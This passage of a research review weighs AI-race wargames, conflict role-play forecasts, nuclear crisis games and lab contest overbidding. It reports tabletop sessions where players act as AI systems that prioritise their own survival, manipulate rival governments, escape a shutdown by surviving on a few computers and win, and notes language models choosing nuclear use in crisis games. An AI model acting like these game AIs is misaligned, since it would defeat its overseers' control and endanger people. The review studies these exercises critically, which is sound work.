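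In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints. Anyone can download and run it, so the government loses the leverage it had when it only needed to deal with FlowGPT's developer. This illustrates how one developer's restraint can lose its value when a rival does not follow. However, the rival's behaviour is scripted, so only the officials' reactions count as evidence.

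Those reactions mostly concern cooperation. The officials debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They thought the crisis required international cooperation but found negotiations too slow, and wanted agreements that governments could activate quickly. All the players in a session were in the same cabinet, so their view that negotiations were too slow probably came from their judgment of how diplomacy works rather than from talks between opposing teams. Senior officials do have experience to base that judgment on.

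### Preparedness and prediction

Girven writes that the goal of RAND's exercises is "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues argue that the government probably cannot deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance, because nobody knows what form its effects will take. They expect policy to develop through crises, and they use the exercises to learn what information and plans officials would want during one.

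Two Moonshots can be a good exercise even if China never starts a $200 billion programme, because knowing that officials want a way to check claims about AGI would be useful in many other situations. RAND picks scenarios that are serious enough to rehearse, so the number of runs that feature a race is not evidence of how likely a race is.

Girven also makes a more ambitious claim, that the sessions are a growing body of evidence about how people reason when technology moves faster than their understanding. This is a claim about real behaviour, so the usual questions about who played and what the exercise left out still apply, despite the disclaimer about prediction. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends once they have enough runs of a scenario, so that they can judge which policies are best. Those judgments will depend at least partly on predictions about what officials would do.

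### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project is a non-profit forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who previously worked on governance at OpenAI. It published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI accelerates AI research and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. The group runs a tabletop exercise on the same theme and lets others run it.

*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event listing from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a session of three to four hours. The scenario starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has built an AI that can work like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. Players represent the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AI systems themselves. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months.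 A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and decides the results of contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain.

The biggest difference from Intelligence Rising is that some players act as the AI systems and try to achieve the AIs' goals. They can do this by setting the other players against each other, which lets them exploit a race between two governments. In Intelligence Rising, teams build AI, and a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

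In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing this role. About a dozen people took part, in roles that included a US president, a chief of staff and a single representative of the whole AI safety community. Adler began by rolling dice for the AI's values, and the resulting AI would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not evil. It became more capable in each round, at the pace of the *AI 2027* forecast.

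This is an anecdote about one session, but it shows how much the designers decide before the players make any choices. They set the speed of progress and the range of values the dice can produce. If half the possible rolls gave a dangerous AI, about half the sessions would include one, whatever the real odds are. Adler also points out that a human player's plans are probably worse than those of a real superintelligence. The facilitator therefore has to decide how much better a superintelligence would do, without any human experience to go on.

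Endings vary widely, and one person who played two versions of the exercise has described opposite results. In the first version, the American president took the risk of AI catastrophe very seriously and led an international agreement to pause development. China could not win support for its counterproposal even from economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. The pause succeeded, and the humans won easily. In the second version, China's government held those views instead, but it had less computing power and little to offer an American government that was ahead and did not want a deal. At one point, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing hardware, and the AIs won easily.

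Two sessions can't establish that the success of a pause depends on which country proposes it, because the AI's goals and many of the players' decisions also differed. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese player could have pushed harder for an early deal. The players outside the Chinese team were trying to act as they expected real companies and governments to act, so a stubborn American government in the game shows that the players expected the real one to be stubborn.

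International agreements can also come too late. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* includes a player's account of an AI wargame with well-known AI thinkers and former officials. An AI openly went rogue, and the players coordinated an international shutdown, but this took months and a copy survived on a few computers. At the end the players largely agreed that the AI would probably win, so their defeat was based on their opinion of what a superintelligence could do. Their decision to cooperate is more informative, because it contradicts the idea that governments in such games always fail to agree.

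The AI Futures Project has not published a systematic record of its runs. Without a list of players, rules, dice rolls and endings, nobody can calculate how often pauses succeed or tell whether the published accounts are typical, since sessions with dramatic endings are more likely to be written up. The quality of adjudication is uncertain too. In the discussion of *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a player who had taken part in an AI Futures wargame felt that it depended on quick improvised rulings, and wished for accurate responses to creative strategies. The same player thought they had learned about as much from a 90-minute game as from the AI Futures one, which took more than six hours.

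*AI 2027* drew partly on wargames, and the exercise now uses the scenario's pace of progress. A session that unfolds much like *AI 2027* is therefore weak evidence that the scenario is right.

### Comparing the three kinds of exercise

| | Intelligence Rising | RAND's Day After AGI | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Mostly students and professionals in AI or AI policy | Officials, former officials and policy analysts | People who know AI or national security, and members of community groups |
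| Who plays the rivals | Teams for two governments and two companies | Nobody | Players for governments and a leading company |
| Who plays the AI | Nobody | Nobody | One or more players |
| What determines events | Players' moves, dice and the facilitator | A script | Players' moves, dice and the facilitator |
| Reward for winning | Explicit victory conditions | None | Players pursue their characters' goals |
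| Published record | A study of 43 games, partly from memory | Reports on individual scenarios, from notes | Scattered personal accounts |

Players raced far more consistently in Intelligence Rising than in RAND's exercises. The officials and analysts in RAND's exercises may have been more cautious, but the rules could also explain the difference. In Intelligence Rising, a team that holds back can lose to one that doesn't. A RAND player who recommends an understanding with China risks nothing, because no rival can exploit it and the session ends soon afterwards. Because both the players and the rules differed, we can't tell which mattered more.

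The three kinds of exercise agree more closely about timing. Intelligence Rising often ended in hurried negotiations that failed. The European officials found negotiations too slow, RAND's players wanted a back channel to China before the crisis, and the Chinese side in the AI Futures game had only about nine months to get a deal before superintelligence. The agreement among such different groups is encouraging, but all three kinds of exercise put people under pressure for a few hours in a fast-moving scenario, which alone would make late diplomacy look hopeless. A fairer test would give some groups a working channel to the other side from the start, with real players at both ends, and compare their results with those of groups that had to build one during the crisis.

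## How well wargames and role-play have predicted real decisions

Nobody can fully check AI exercises against reality, because most of the events that players act out have not happened. Role-plays of other conflicts are easier to check, because researchers know how the real conflicts ended. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School ran the most direct tests.

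### Role-playing real conflicts in disguise

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared forecasting methods on six real disputes, hiding the identity of the people involved. In one of them, "Zenith Investment", which Green based on a television documentary about British Steel, senior managers had to decide whether to buy one new steel plant, two or none. Students in groups of ten took roles such as chairman or finance director and met in character for up to an hour, and each group's decision counted as its forecast. Other students read the same material and picked the most likely decision from the same list without role-playing. Green also e-mailed the material to 558 game theory experts, 21 of whom sent back forecasts. British Steel had chosen two plants, as did ten of the 17 role-playing groups.

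Commentators suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds of conflict. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had written about, and combined the results with those from five of the original six. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts. "Chance" is the score expected from picking options at random.

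| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-playing students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel plant investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
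| Iraq and Syria dispute water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-players predicted decisions more accurately than game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be about 1 in 256. The role-players' most common outcome matched the real one in seven conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common prediction.

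The water dispute is the closest of the eight to a race between governments. In 1975 Iraq and Syria massed troops on their border after Syria began filling a reservoir on the Euphrates. In nine of the ten role-plays, the students playing the two military dictatorships avoided war and reached the real outcome, in which Syria released more water. The takeover battle is the closest to a contest between companies, and it was one of the role-players' worst results, with four correct forecasts out of ten. That could easily be luck, since chance alone gives one in four.

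One objection to these tests is that participants who recognised a conflict could remember its outcome. Green asked participants whether they recognised the conflict and excluded those who identified it correctly. Nobody recognised any of the three new conflicts, so this is probably not a serious problem.

The fixed lists of options are more worrying. Researchers compiled six of the eight lists after the conflicts were over, which ensured that something close to the real outcome was on them. The role-players in Green's own sessions also had the list while they negotiated, and knew they would have to match their decision to one of its options. Real forecasters have to think of the options first. Even so, for three conflicts, most of the five people Green asked to rate the options thought none fully matched what had happened. Green then scored each forecast from 0 to 10 by how useful it would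 have been. Role-play averaged 6.6, game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1, so the ranking does not depend on a strict definition of a correct answer.

The choice of cases is also open to question. Green's first study included the board of a drug company deciding what to do about one of its products, and the game theorists did better than the role-players on this case, by 84 percent to 76. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, left it out because the board did not interact with an opponent, and Green later did the same. The reason is sensible, but Armstrong gave it after the results were in, and leaving out the case cut the game theorists' average in the first study from 37 percent to 28. If the case is included with the other eight, the role-players average about 63 percent and the game theorists 37, so the role-players still do better overall.

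The comparison also gave role-play more resources. Ten people spent up to an hour on one steel-plant forecast, while a student judging the same case alone took about 15 minutes. Some of role-play's advantage may come from the extra people and time. A fairer test would give the same resources to groups that discuss the conflict without playing roles. Green also found no sign that the game theorists had built formal models, so the results are better evidence about their intuition than about game theory.

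These are still the best results in favour of using role-play to predict decisions, and strikingly, students produced them. But Green knew of no similar comparisons except Armstrong's and his own. Each forecast also concerned a single decision in a real dispute that someone had described accurately, whereas a game of Intelligence Rising covers about a decade of linked decisions and starts from a situation that is partly a guess. If players got each decision right 62 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, they would get five decisions in a row right about 9 percent of the time.

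### Cold War games and remembered successes

People often defend wargames with stories of games that came true. Green's first study opens with a story a manager told Green about Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. Its executives role-played their competitors in a new market and found the result so implausible that they ignored it. The real market then behaved much as the role-play had, at some cost to the company. Companies whose role-plays were wrong have less reason to tell anyone. An earlier review by Armstrong reports only that people have "claimed" successes for role-play in the military, law and business.

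In the SIGMA games of 1964, a famous military example, American officials and officers acted out an escalating war in Vietnam in which American bombing failed to make North Vietnam give in. The United States began sustained bombing the following year, with the same result. The forecast was correct on an important question, but Americans played the North Vietnamese leaders, and umpires decided what the bombing achieved. The forecast therefore came from the judgement of some well-informed Americans, and it's hard to know how much playing the game contributed to it.

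It's hard to judge how well wargames predict events without a list of the games that were wrong. Suppose an office runs 26 games on different crises, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of resembling later events by luck. The chance that at least one will do so is about 94 percent. If people remember only the games that matched, wargames will seem far more accurate than they are.

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) avoids some of this problem by examining records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972. Many of the players were senior officials, and players rarely used nuclear weapons. *Article Review 120* (Ludvik, 2019) summarises the reasons Pauly found in the records. Players mentioned the fear of retaliation in twelve games, the lack of military need in nine and damage to their country's reputation in eight. They raised ethical objections in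 only three. In a game called DETEX, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons look attractive and safe to use, but the American players still couldn't see how bombing would deter further attacks. This is evidence that experienced players do not always make the choices a game's design encourages.

The players' restraint in these games matches history, since no leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But anyone could have predicted "no nuclear use" in every crisis since then without a wargame and been right every time. The players' reasons are more informative than their restraint, but harder to verify. Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of those reasons debatable. In some scenarios, players may never have been tempted to use nuclear weapons. Pauly describes one only as a "Poland crisis", and NATO did not intervene when Soviet troops invaded Hungary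 and Czechoslovakia.

Pauly also found that senior players were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. If the same is true in wargames about AI, exercises with young players will make governments look more reckless than they are.

Strategists who write scenarios alone may exaggerate the danger even more. *Politically unthinkable* asks why nuclear use occurs in strategists' scenarios but not in practice, and argues that scenario designers should account for the political obstacles leaders face. This is a reason to trust players' choices in an exercise more than the events its author scripted.

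### What kind of knowledge a game produces

Thomas Schelling, an economist who ran crisis games for the American government, defended them on more modest grounds than prediction. Green reports that he argued in 1961 that no straightforward analysis could identify every course a conflict might take. An analyst working alone can list only the moves that come to mind, but an opponent in a game will try something the analyst has overlooked. This is a strong argument for using games to find out what is possible. Green thinks it also implies that role-play should forecast better, but a longer list of possible outcomes doesn't show which is most likely.

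Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, asked how to tell a game's sound lessons from its errors. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), he concludes that games can produce valid knowledge useful for planning, but also "valid-looking garbage". CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, held long discussions with Rubel's department about how professional games fail, and recorded them in *Wargame Pathologies*. The influence of facilitators in Intelligence Rising is one example of what can go wrong.

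Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider go further than Schelling and treat games as data for social science. Their case is strongest for events that are rare, secret or still in the future, which researchers have few other ways to study. But using games as data requires complete records, which few of the AI exercises have.

Whether a game can support a forecast also depends on what its designers wanted to learn. Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer and researcher at RAND, distinguishes four types of policy game:

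- **System exploration** games bring together people who understand different parts of a problem, to work out how the parts affect one another.
- **Alternative conditions** games put players in situations that differ in some important respect, and compare what they decide.
- **Innovation** games look for new plans and options.
- **Evaluation** games test an existing plan to see how well it holds up.

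Intelligence Rising is mainly a system exploration game. RAND's Day After AGI exercises have elements of both system exploration and innovation games, since RAND records the plans that players wish they had. Both types of game can show a forecaster which possibilities to consider, but they provide little basis for estimating how likely those possibilities are.

Alternative conditions games are better suited to forecasting, because they can support statements such as "governments will cheat less if inspections are stricter". An evaluation game can also support a forecast of how a plan would work out, if the rules that turn moves into results are realistic. Nobody has had much chance to check whether such rules are realistic for AI.

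### Experimental wargames

An experimental wargame is a strict version of an alternative conditions game. In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) say that designers must assign players to conditions at random, change one factor at a time, repeat the game often, record what players do, and avoid nudging them towards a particular answer. Traditional games rarely meet these requirements. Letchford and colleagues give an International Institute for Strategic Studies exercise about an AI arms race as one example of a one-off game.

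*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports results from the International Crisis War Game, which used the stricter method with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized the region. In the second, it invaded Our State and prepared its nuclear forces. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario and chose from 16 kinds of action, including diplomacy, air strikes and nuclear attack. No umpire decided whether a plan worked.

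The researchers varied only what each team knew about cyber weapons. Some teams learned that they could probably disable the neighbour's nuclear command system, some that the neighbour could probably disable theirs, some both and some neither. The results differed from the prediction of many scholars that the vulnerable teams would be the most dangerous, because they might launch their weapons before losing control of them.

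| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| We can disable their system | 41% | 21% |
| Each side can disable the other's | 38% | 11% |
| They can disable our system | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side can | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 percent did, and all of those teams had a cyber weapon. That is only about ten teams, but if the four groups were roughly equal in size, all ten would rarely have had one by chance. The difference in nuclear alerts is much weaker evidence, because groups of about 30 teams could easily differ that much by chance.

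Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in a cyber weapon is more dangerous than fear of one. However, the players had been told that their weapon would probably work, so using it did not necessarily show overconfidence. The teams without the weapon provide better evidence of overconfidence, because more than 30 percent of them still included a cyberattack on the neighbour's nuclear command system in their plans for the second scenario.

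Fear also led some vulnerable teams to give junior commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or to hand the decision to an automatic system, so that an attack on the command system could not stop them from retaliating. This increased the risk of an accident.

In this game, the teams with a temporary advantage were more aggressive, which is relevant to the prediction that the side behind in an AI race will attack the leader. The result shouldn't be applied directly to AI, but it gives researchers a good reason to test what leaders do as well as what their rivals do.

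**How often an outcome occurs depends heavily on the game.** In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 online games of SIGNAL, a three-player game about nuclear escalation. In 209 games, the two nuclear powers had only large nuclear weapons. In the other 216, they also had smaller or more specialised ones, which some strategists fear would make nuclear war more likely. Reddie and Goldblum found no significant difference in nuclear use between the two sets of games. When they gave survey respondents similar choices, however, the extra weapons made nuclear use significantly more likely. We can't tell which method came closer to the truth, because no real nuclear war has tested the question.

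Even after 425 games, the effect of the extra weapons remains uncertain. Reddie and Goldblum's figures imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73 percent of the games without the extra weapons. With them, the true figure could plausibly range from about 64 to 81 percent, so the extra weapons might still substantially raise or lower nuclear use.

The 73 percent figure is a reason for caution. Senior officials in the Cold War games rarely used nuclear weapons, and 9 percent of teams did so in Schneider and colleagues' more dangerous scenario. Language models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the crisis games reported in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026). None of these numbers is an estimate of how often real governments would use nuclear weapons.

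### What an AI race version would vary

An experimental wargame about AI could study questions that Intelligence Rising leaves open. Designers could randomly choose which company starts six months behind and see whether its players do less safety work. They could show some teams a rival's safety budget and hide it from others, to see whether companies copy each other's shortcuts. Or they could use the same treaty in every game and vary only the share of cheating that inspectors catch, with 90 percent in half the games and 30 percent in the other half.

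Fixed rules would have to replace most of the facilitator's rulings, since a facilitator who expects treaties to fail could influence both groups. The designers should also hide which turn is the last. SIGNAL players knew when the game would end and could attack in the final round without fear of retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum left that round out, the share of games with nuclear use fell from about 73 to 61 percent in the group without the extra weapons. The drop doesn't prove that knowing the ending encouraged attacks, because leaving out any round would lower the figure somewhat, but a random ending would rule out that effect.

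Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju (2021) explain in *Experiences with SIGNAL* that researchers need more games to detect smaller effects. Suppose somebody breaks the treaty in half of the games with weak inspections. The table shows roughly how many games would give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement at the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

| Treaty-breaking with strong inspections | Games with each kind of inspection | Total games |
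|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 72 |
| 30% | 91 | 182 |
| 40% | 385 | 770 |

The sample size has to be the number of games, not players, because players in the same game influence one another. For example, ten people who negotiate one treaty provide one observation of whether it survived.

Running 182 games would take about 16 years at the pace of the 43 games in the Intelligence Rising study. RAND has run its shorter exercise hundreds of times, so 182 games is achievable if the game is simple enough. Moving online also helps, but players can still be hard to find. Whetzel and colleagues had an audience of thousands for SIGNAL, yet people often waited several minutes for two opponents and complained about the wait. Some of the researchers took turns on "play duty", logging in when someone needed an opponent.

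Officials would be much harder to recruit than members of the public, and 182 games with ten players each would have 1,820 places to fill. A practical design might use students and AI professionals for most of the games and officials for a few dozen, to test whether stricter inspections change officials' behaviour in the same direction. A few dozen games could reveal a large difference between the groups but would probably miss a small one.

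Researchers could also repeat Green's test on decisions about AI. Green recommends using unresolved conflicts, which would prevent anyone from remembering the answer or writing the options with hindsight. Groups could role-play a company's pending decision on whether to delay a new model, or two governments' next round of talks. If the researchers published every forecast in advance and scored all of them later, they would learn how often such role-plays predict outcomes correctly.

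## Overbidding in laboratory contests

Economists study competition in the laboratory mainly through contests, in which rivals spend resources to win a prize and the losers do not recover what they spent. Lobbying, lawsuits and patent races fit this description. People in these experiments usually overbid, spending more than the Nash equilibrium amount. This overbidding is the main laboratory evidence for the claim that rivals in an AI race would spend too much.

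### The Tullock contest

The most common laboratory contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980, works like a raffle. Players buy as many tickets as they like and a random draw picks the winner, so each player's chance of winning is their share of total spending. *Behavior in Contests* (Sheremeta, 2014) sets out the equilibrium.

Suppose n players compete for a prize worth V. One player spends x, and the others spend Y between them. The player's expected profit is

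V × x/(x + Y) − x

An extra point of spending costs 1 and adds VY/(x + Y)² to the player's expected winnings. This gain shrinks as x grows, so the player should stop when it equals 1. In equilibrium all the players spend the same amount, which makes Y equal to (n − 1)x and total spending equal to nx. Substituting these gives V(n − 1)x/(nx)² = 1, and therefore

x = (n − 1)V/n²

The players together spend (n − 1)V/n, which is half the prize with two players and three-quarters with four. They would all do better if they agreed to spend nothing and let chance decide, but then any player could win for certain by spending one point.

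The table shows a contest for a prize of 120 points, first in equilibrium and then with everyone spending 72 percent more, the typical rate of overbidding in experiments.

| Prize of 120 points | Two players | Four players |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium spending per player | 30 | 22.5 |
| Equilibrium total | 60 | 90 |
| Expected profit per player | 30 | 7.5 |
| Spending per player with 72% overbidding | 51.6 | 38.7 |
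| Total with 72% overbidding | 103.2 | 154.8 |
| Expected profit per player | 8.4 | −8.7 |

The same rate of overbidding leaves two players with a small profit and four players with a loss. Two players lose money on average only if they overbid by more than 100 percent, while four players lose money if they overbid by more than 33 percent.

Rivals' overbidding doesn't justify overbidding in return. If three players spend 38.7 points each, a fourth who cares only about money should spend about 2, because further tickets would add too little to the chance of winning to cover their price. Whatever such a player believes about the others, they should never spend more than a quarter of the prize, which is 30 points here. A company that says it must spend heavily because its rivals do needs a different model to support this argument.

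### How much people overbid

*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) collected 30 studies of Tullock contests in which all the players started in the same position. In the earliest, from 1989, Millner and Pratt had pairs of participants compete for $8. In equilibrium, each participant would have spent $2, but the average was $2.24, or 12 percent more. Later studies usually found much more overbidding. Across all 30 studies, the median overbidding rate was 72 percent, and overbidding was statistically significant in 28.

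The median of 72 percent covers 39 treatments from 30 studies, because some studies tested several versions of the contest. Each treatment counts equally, however many people took part. Sheremeta co-wrote 11 of the studies and does not describe a systematic search for others. The selection of studies probably doesn't explain the overbidding, since 18 of the other 19 also found it, but it is a reason not to treat 72 percent as precise.

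The number of players also makes a large difference. Grouping Sheremeta's 39 treatments by the size of the contest gives the following medians.

| Players | Treatments | Median overbidding | Total spending at that rate, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 5 | 66% | 111% |
| 4 | 13 | 90% | 143% |
| 5, 9 or 10 | 3 | 230% | 293% |

Lim, Matros and Turocy varied the number of players within one experiment. Participants overbid by 30 percent with two players, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. If AI developers behaved similarly, a race among many of them would waste more money than a race between two.

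Sheremeta found that people overbid more when they had a larger budget relative to the prize. Two later papers with the same main title reanalysed the 39 treatments. Chowdhury and Moffatt (2016) found that overbidding rises with the budget and then falls, and they estimated that it peaks when the budget is about one and a half times the prize. A bigger budget gives a confused player more room to overspend, but people with a lot of money may care less about winning a little more.

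Chowdhury and Marini (2023) found that people overbid less in countries with more ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity. However, the studies took place in only five countries (the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy), so almost any other difference between them could be responsible, and the researchers advise caution. The lack of studies from China is a bigger problem for predictions about an AI race.

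They also found that people overbid by about 45 percentage points more when they play only once. But only three of the 30 studies used one-off contests, and one of those three supplied five of the seven treatments. Both papers reuse Sheremeta's data, so neither adds new evidence that people overbid.

Participants vary widely in how much they spend, although in equilibrium everyone would spend the same amount. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports an experiment in which almost 80 percent of people spent more than the equilibrium amount. The rest spent that amount or less, some of them much less. The 2013 survey reports that people who dislike risk or losses spend less. In one experiment, women spent 25 percent more than men, and people who called religion very important in their daily lives spent 26 percent less than others. Individuals also change their behaviour from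 round to round, and often spend more after a win even though each draw is independent. An average over hundreds of participants is therefore a poor guide to what one chief executive will do.

### Explanations for overbidding

People may overbid because they value winning for its own sake, which is called joy of winning. If a win is worth an extra w points to each of n players competing for a prize of V points, the equilibrium bid becomes (n − 1)(V + w)/n². Overbidding by 72 percent would then mean that people value winning at 72 percent of the prize. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) reports this calculation for a three-player contest and gets about 50 percent of the prize. The calculation doesn't test the explanation, because it assumes that joy of winning causes all the overbidding.

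Sheremeta ran a better test in 2010 by offering a prize worth nothing. After 30 rounds of a four-player contest for 120 points, participants bid once more, knowing that they would have to pay their bids and would receive no money if they won. More than 40 percent bid anyway, and they tended to be the people who had bid more for the real prize, though the correlation was fairly weak (0.31). Some participants may have bid only because the experimenter asked them to, and people who misunderstood the earlier rounds may have misunderstood this one too.

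People also overbid when the prize is shared and nobody wins outright. In *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026) ran four-player contests that divided 100 points in proportion to spending. The equilibrium spending was 18.75 points each, the same as in a raffle, but participants in the control group spent 27.5 on average, 47 percent more. Joy of winning may explain part of the overbidding in raffles, but something else must explain it here.

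Some people are spiteful, meaning that they want to finish ahead of their rivals even if it costs them money. A player who cares only about doing better than the average rival should spend V/n, the prize divided by the number of players. With a prize of 120 points, that is 60 points with two players and 30 with four, which is overbidding by 100 percent and 33 percent. Spite alone therefore predicts that overbidding will shrink as contests get larger, but in experiments it grows.

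Spite could still matter in small contests. Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter measured people's attitudes to others' earnings separately from the contest, and found that spiteful people and people who dislike inequality competed harder. Mago, Savikhin and Sheremeta found that players spent less when they could see photographs of their opponents, although the money at stake was the same. The second result is better evidence that feelings towards rivals affect spending, because the experimenters controlled who saw the photographs.

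Overbidding is an easy mistake to make because it reduces average earnings only slightly. If the other three players spend 22.5 points each, a player who doubles their own spending from 22.5 to 45 still expects to earn 3 points, down from 7.5. That difference is hard to notice when a random draw gives each player either 120 points or nothing in each round.

Sheremeta tested this explanation in 2011 by changing the maximum bid in a four-player contest for 120 points. One group could bid up to 60 points and the other up to 40. The equilibrium bid was 22.5 points in both groups, but random bids would average 30 in the first and 20 in the second. The actual bids averaged 29.3 and 21.0.

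Those numbers are very close to what random choice would produce. The test doesn't isolate random choice, though, because a limit of 40 also restrains someone who enjoys winning and would otherwise spend 55. The survey also uses low limits to explain the two studies without significant overbidding. That explanation fits one of them, in which the limit was 20 and the equilibrium 13.5. In the other, the limit was 24 and the equilibrium 8, so random choices would have averaged 12, or 50 percent above equilibrium, but people spent almost exactly the equilibrium amount.

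Impulsive choices may also contribute to overbidding. Sheremeta's 2018 review reports that scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, may be among the best predictors of who overbids.

People tend to overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones. Baharad and Nitzan showed mathematically that this can cause overbidding, but only in contests with many players. Under a standard formula for the distortion, 15 players should each spend about 7 percent of the prize, compared with 6 percent in the equilibrium without distortion. Four players should each spend about 11 percent instead of almost 19. Two players should each spend about 13 percent instead of 25, because extra spending seems to add less to their chances than it does.

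No experiment in the survey isolates this explanation. A model that combined misjudged probabilities and joy of winning fit the data well in two studies, but a model with two adjustable causes can fit many patterns. Misjudged probabilities alone would lead to too little spending in a contest between a few leading developers.

### Which explanations could apply to a company

Joy of winning could raise spending at a company whose founder wants to be the first to build a very powerful AI. That spending may make sense by the founder's own standards and still waste the shareholders' money, so whether it is excessive depends on whose interests count.

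Companies probably have a financial reason to care about their rank, even if nobody in them is spiteful, because engineers, customers and investors may leave a company that falls behind. A common reply is that markets limit overbidding, because companies that waste money go bankrupt and better-run ones survive.

Duffy and colleagues tested a version of this idea in a preregistered experiment with 336 students. After each round, there was a 10 percent chance that a new participant would replace one of the four players. The replaced player was the one who had earned least in that round in half the sessions, and was picked at random in the other half. Players earned more the longer they stayed, so those in sessions that removed the lowest earner had a strong reason to avoid coming last.

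The threat of removal made spending steadier and somewhat lower. With the first three of the 11 replacement cycles excluded, players under threat spent 25.0 points on average and the others spent 27.7. Across all 11 cycles, the difference was not statistically significant. Even 25 points is a third more than the profit-maximising amount of 18.75, and it is exactly what players should spend if they care only about their relative earnings. If four players each spend 25, their total spending equals the 100-point prize. Competition for survival may therefore eliminate companies' most extreme spending without making a race profitable.

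Simple mistakes seem less likely in a company with analysts and a board, and groups in experiments do overbid less than individuals. But an AI company cannot practise the same race 30 times, and it may be spending other people's money. Price and Sheremeta, in *Endowment Origin, Demographic Effects and Individual Preferences in Contests*, found that people overbid less when they had earned their budget than when the experimenter had given it to them. A start-up with large sums from investors might be similarly careless, although investors can demand explanations and the experimenter did not.

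Overconfidence is another plausible cause of overbidding, but the evidence for it is mostly theoretical. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) models players who overestimate how much their own effort affects the result. In the model, slight overconfidence raises everyone's spending but strong overconfidence lowers it, and the threshold depends on the number of players. More overconfidence always attracts more entrants. The added entrants could matter for AI even if each company spends no more than it should, because total spending rises with the number of competitors.

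It would be much harder to show that real AI companies overbid than to show that students do, because nobody knows what the companies' prize is worth. If four companies compete in a Tullock contest, each should spend $187.5 billion for a $1 trillion prize, but $750 billion for a $4 trillion prize. The same budget could therefore be reckless or cautious, depending on which value is right.

### Contests with little or no overbidding

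Whether people overbid depends on the type of contest. In a rank-order tournament, each player's performance is their effort plus some luck, and the best performance wins. Economists use this model for employees competing for a promotion. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024) reports that people do not necessarily overbid in these tournaments, and Sheremeta's 2013 survey finds that theory predicts their average effort well.

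One possible reason is that each extra unit of effort in these experiments usually costs more than the last, whereas every raffle ticket costs the same. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy found that rising costs brought spending closer to equilibrium in a contest that divided the prize in proportion to spending. A shortage of chips or skilled engineers could similarly restrain AI companies by making rapid expansion increasingly expensive.

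In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder always wins and everyone pays their own bid. Chowdhury and colleagues report overbidding with more than two players, but two players often spend about the equilibrium amount, which is already high. Suppose the prize is 120 points and a rival is equally likely to bid anything from 0 to 120. A bid of b then wins with probability b/120 and returns b points on average, so every bid in this range has an expected profit of zero. If both players bid at random in this way, neither can do better by changing strategy, and they spend an average of 60 each, which together equals the entire prize. In practice, bids cluster near the top and bottom of the range. Even in a live two-player version where bids can keep rising, *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) found a median price of only half the prize.

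An all-pay auction is a better model of an AI race if a tiny lead decides everything, while a contest that divides the prize is a better model if several companies can share the market. Two companies could waste more money in an all-pay auction without overbidding than they would in a raffle with overbidding.

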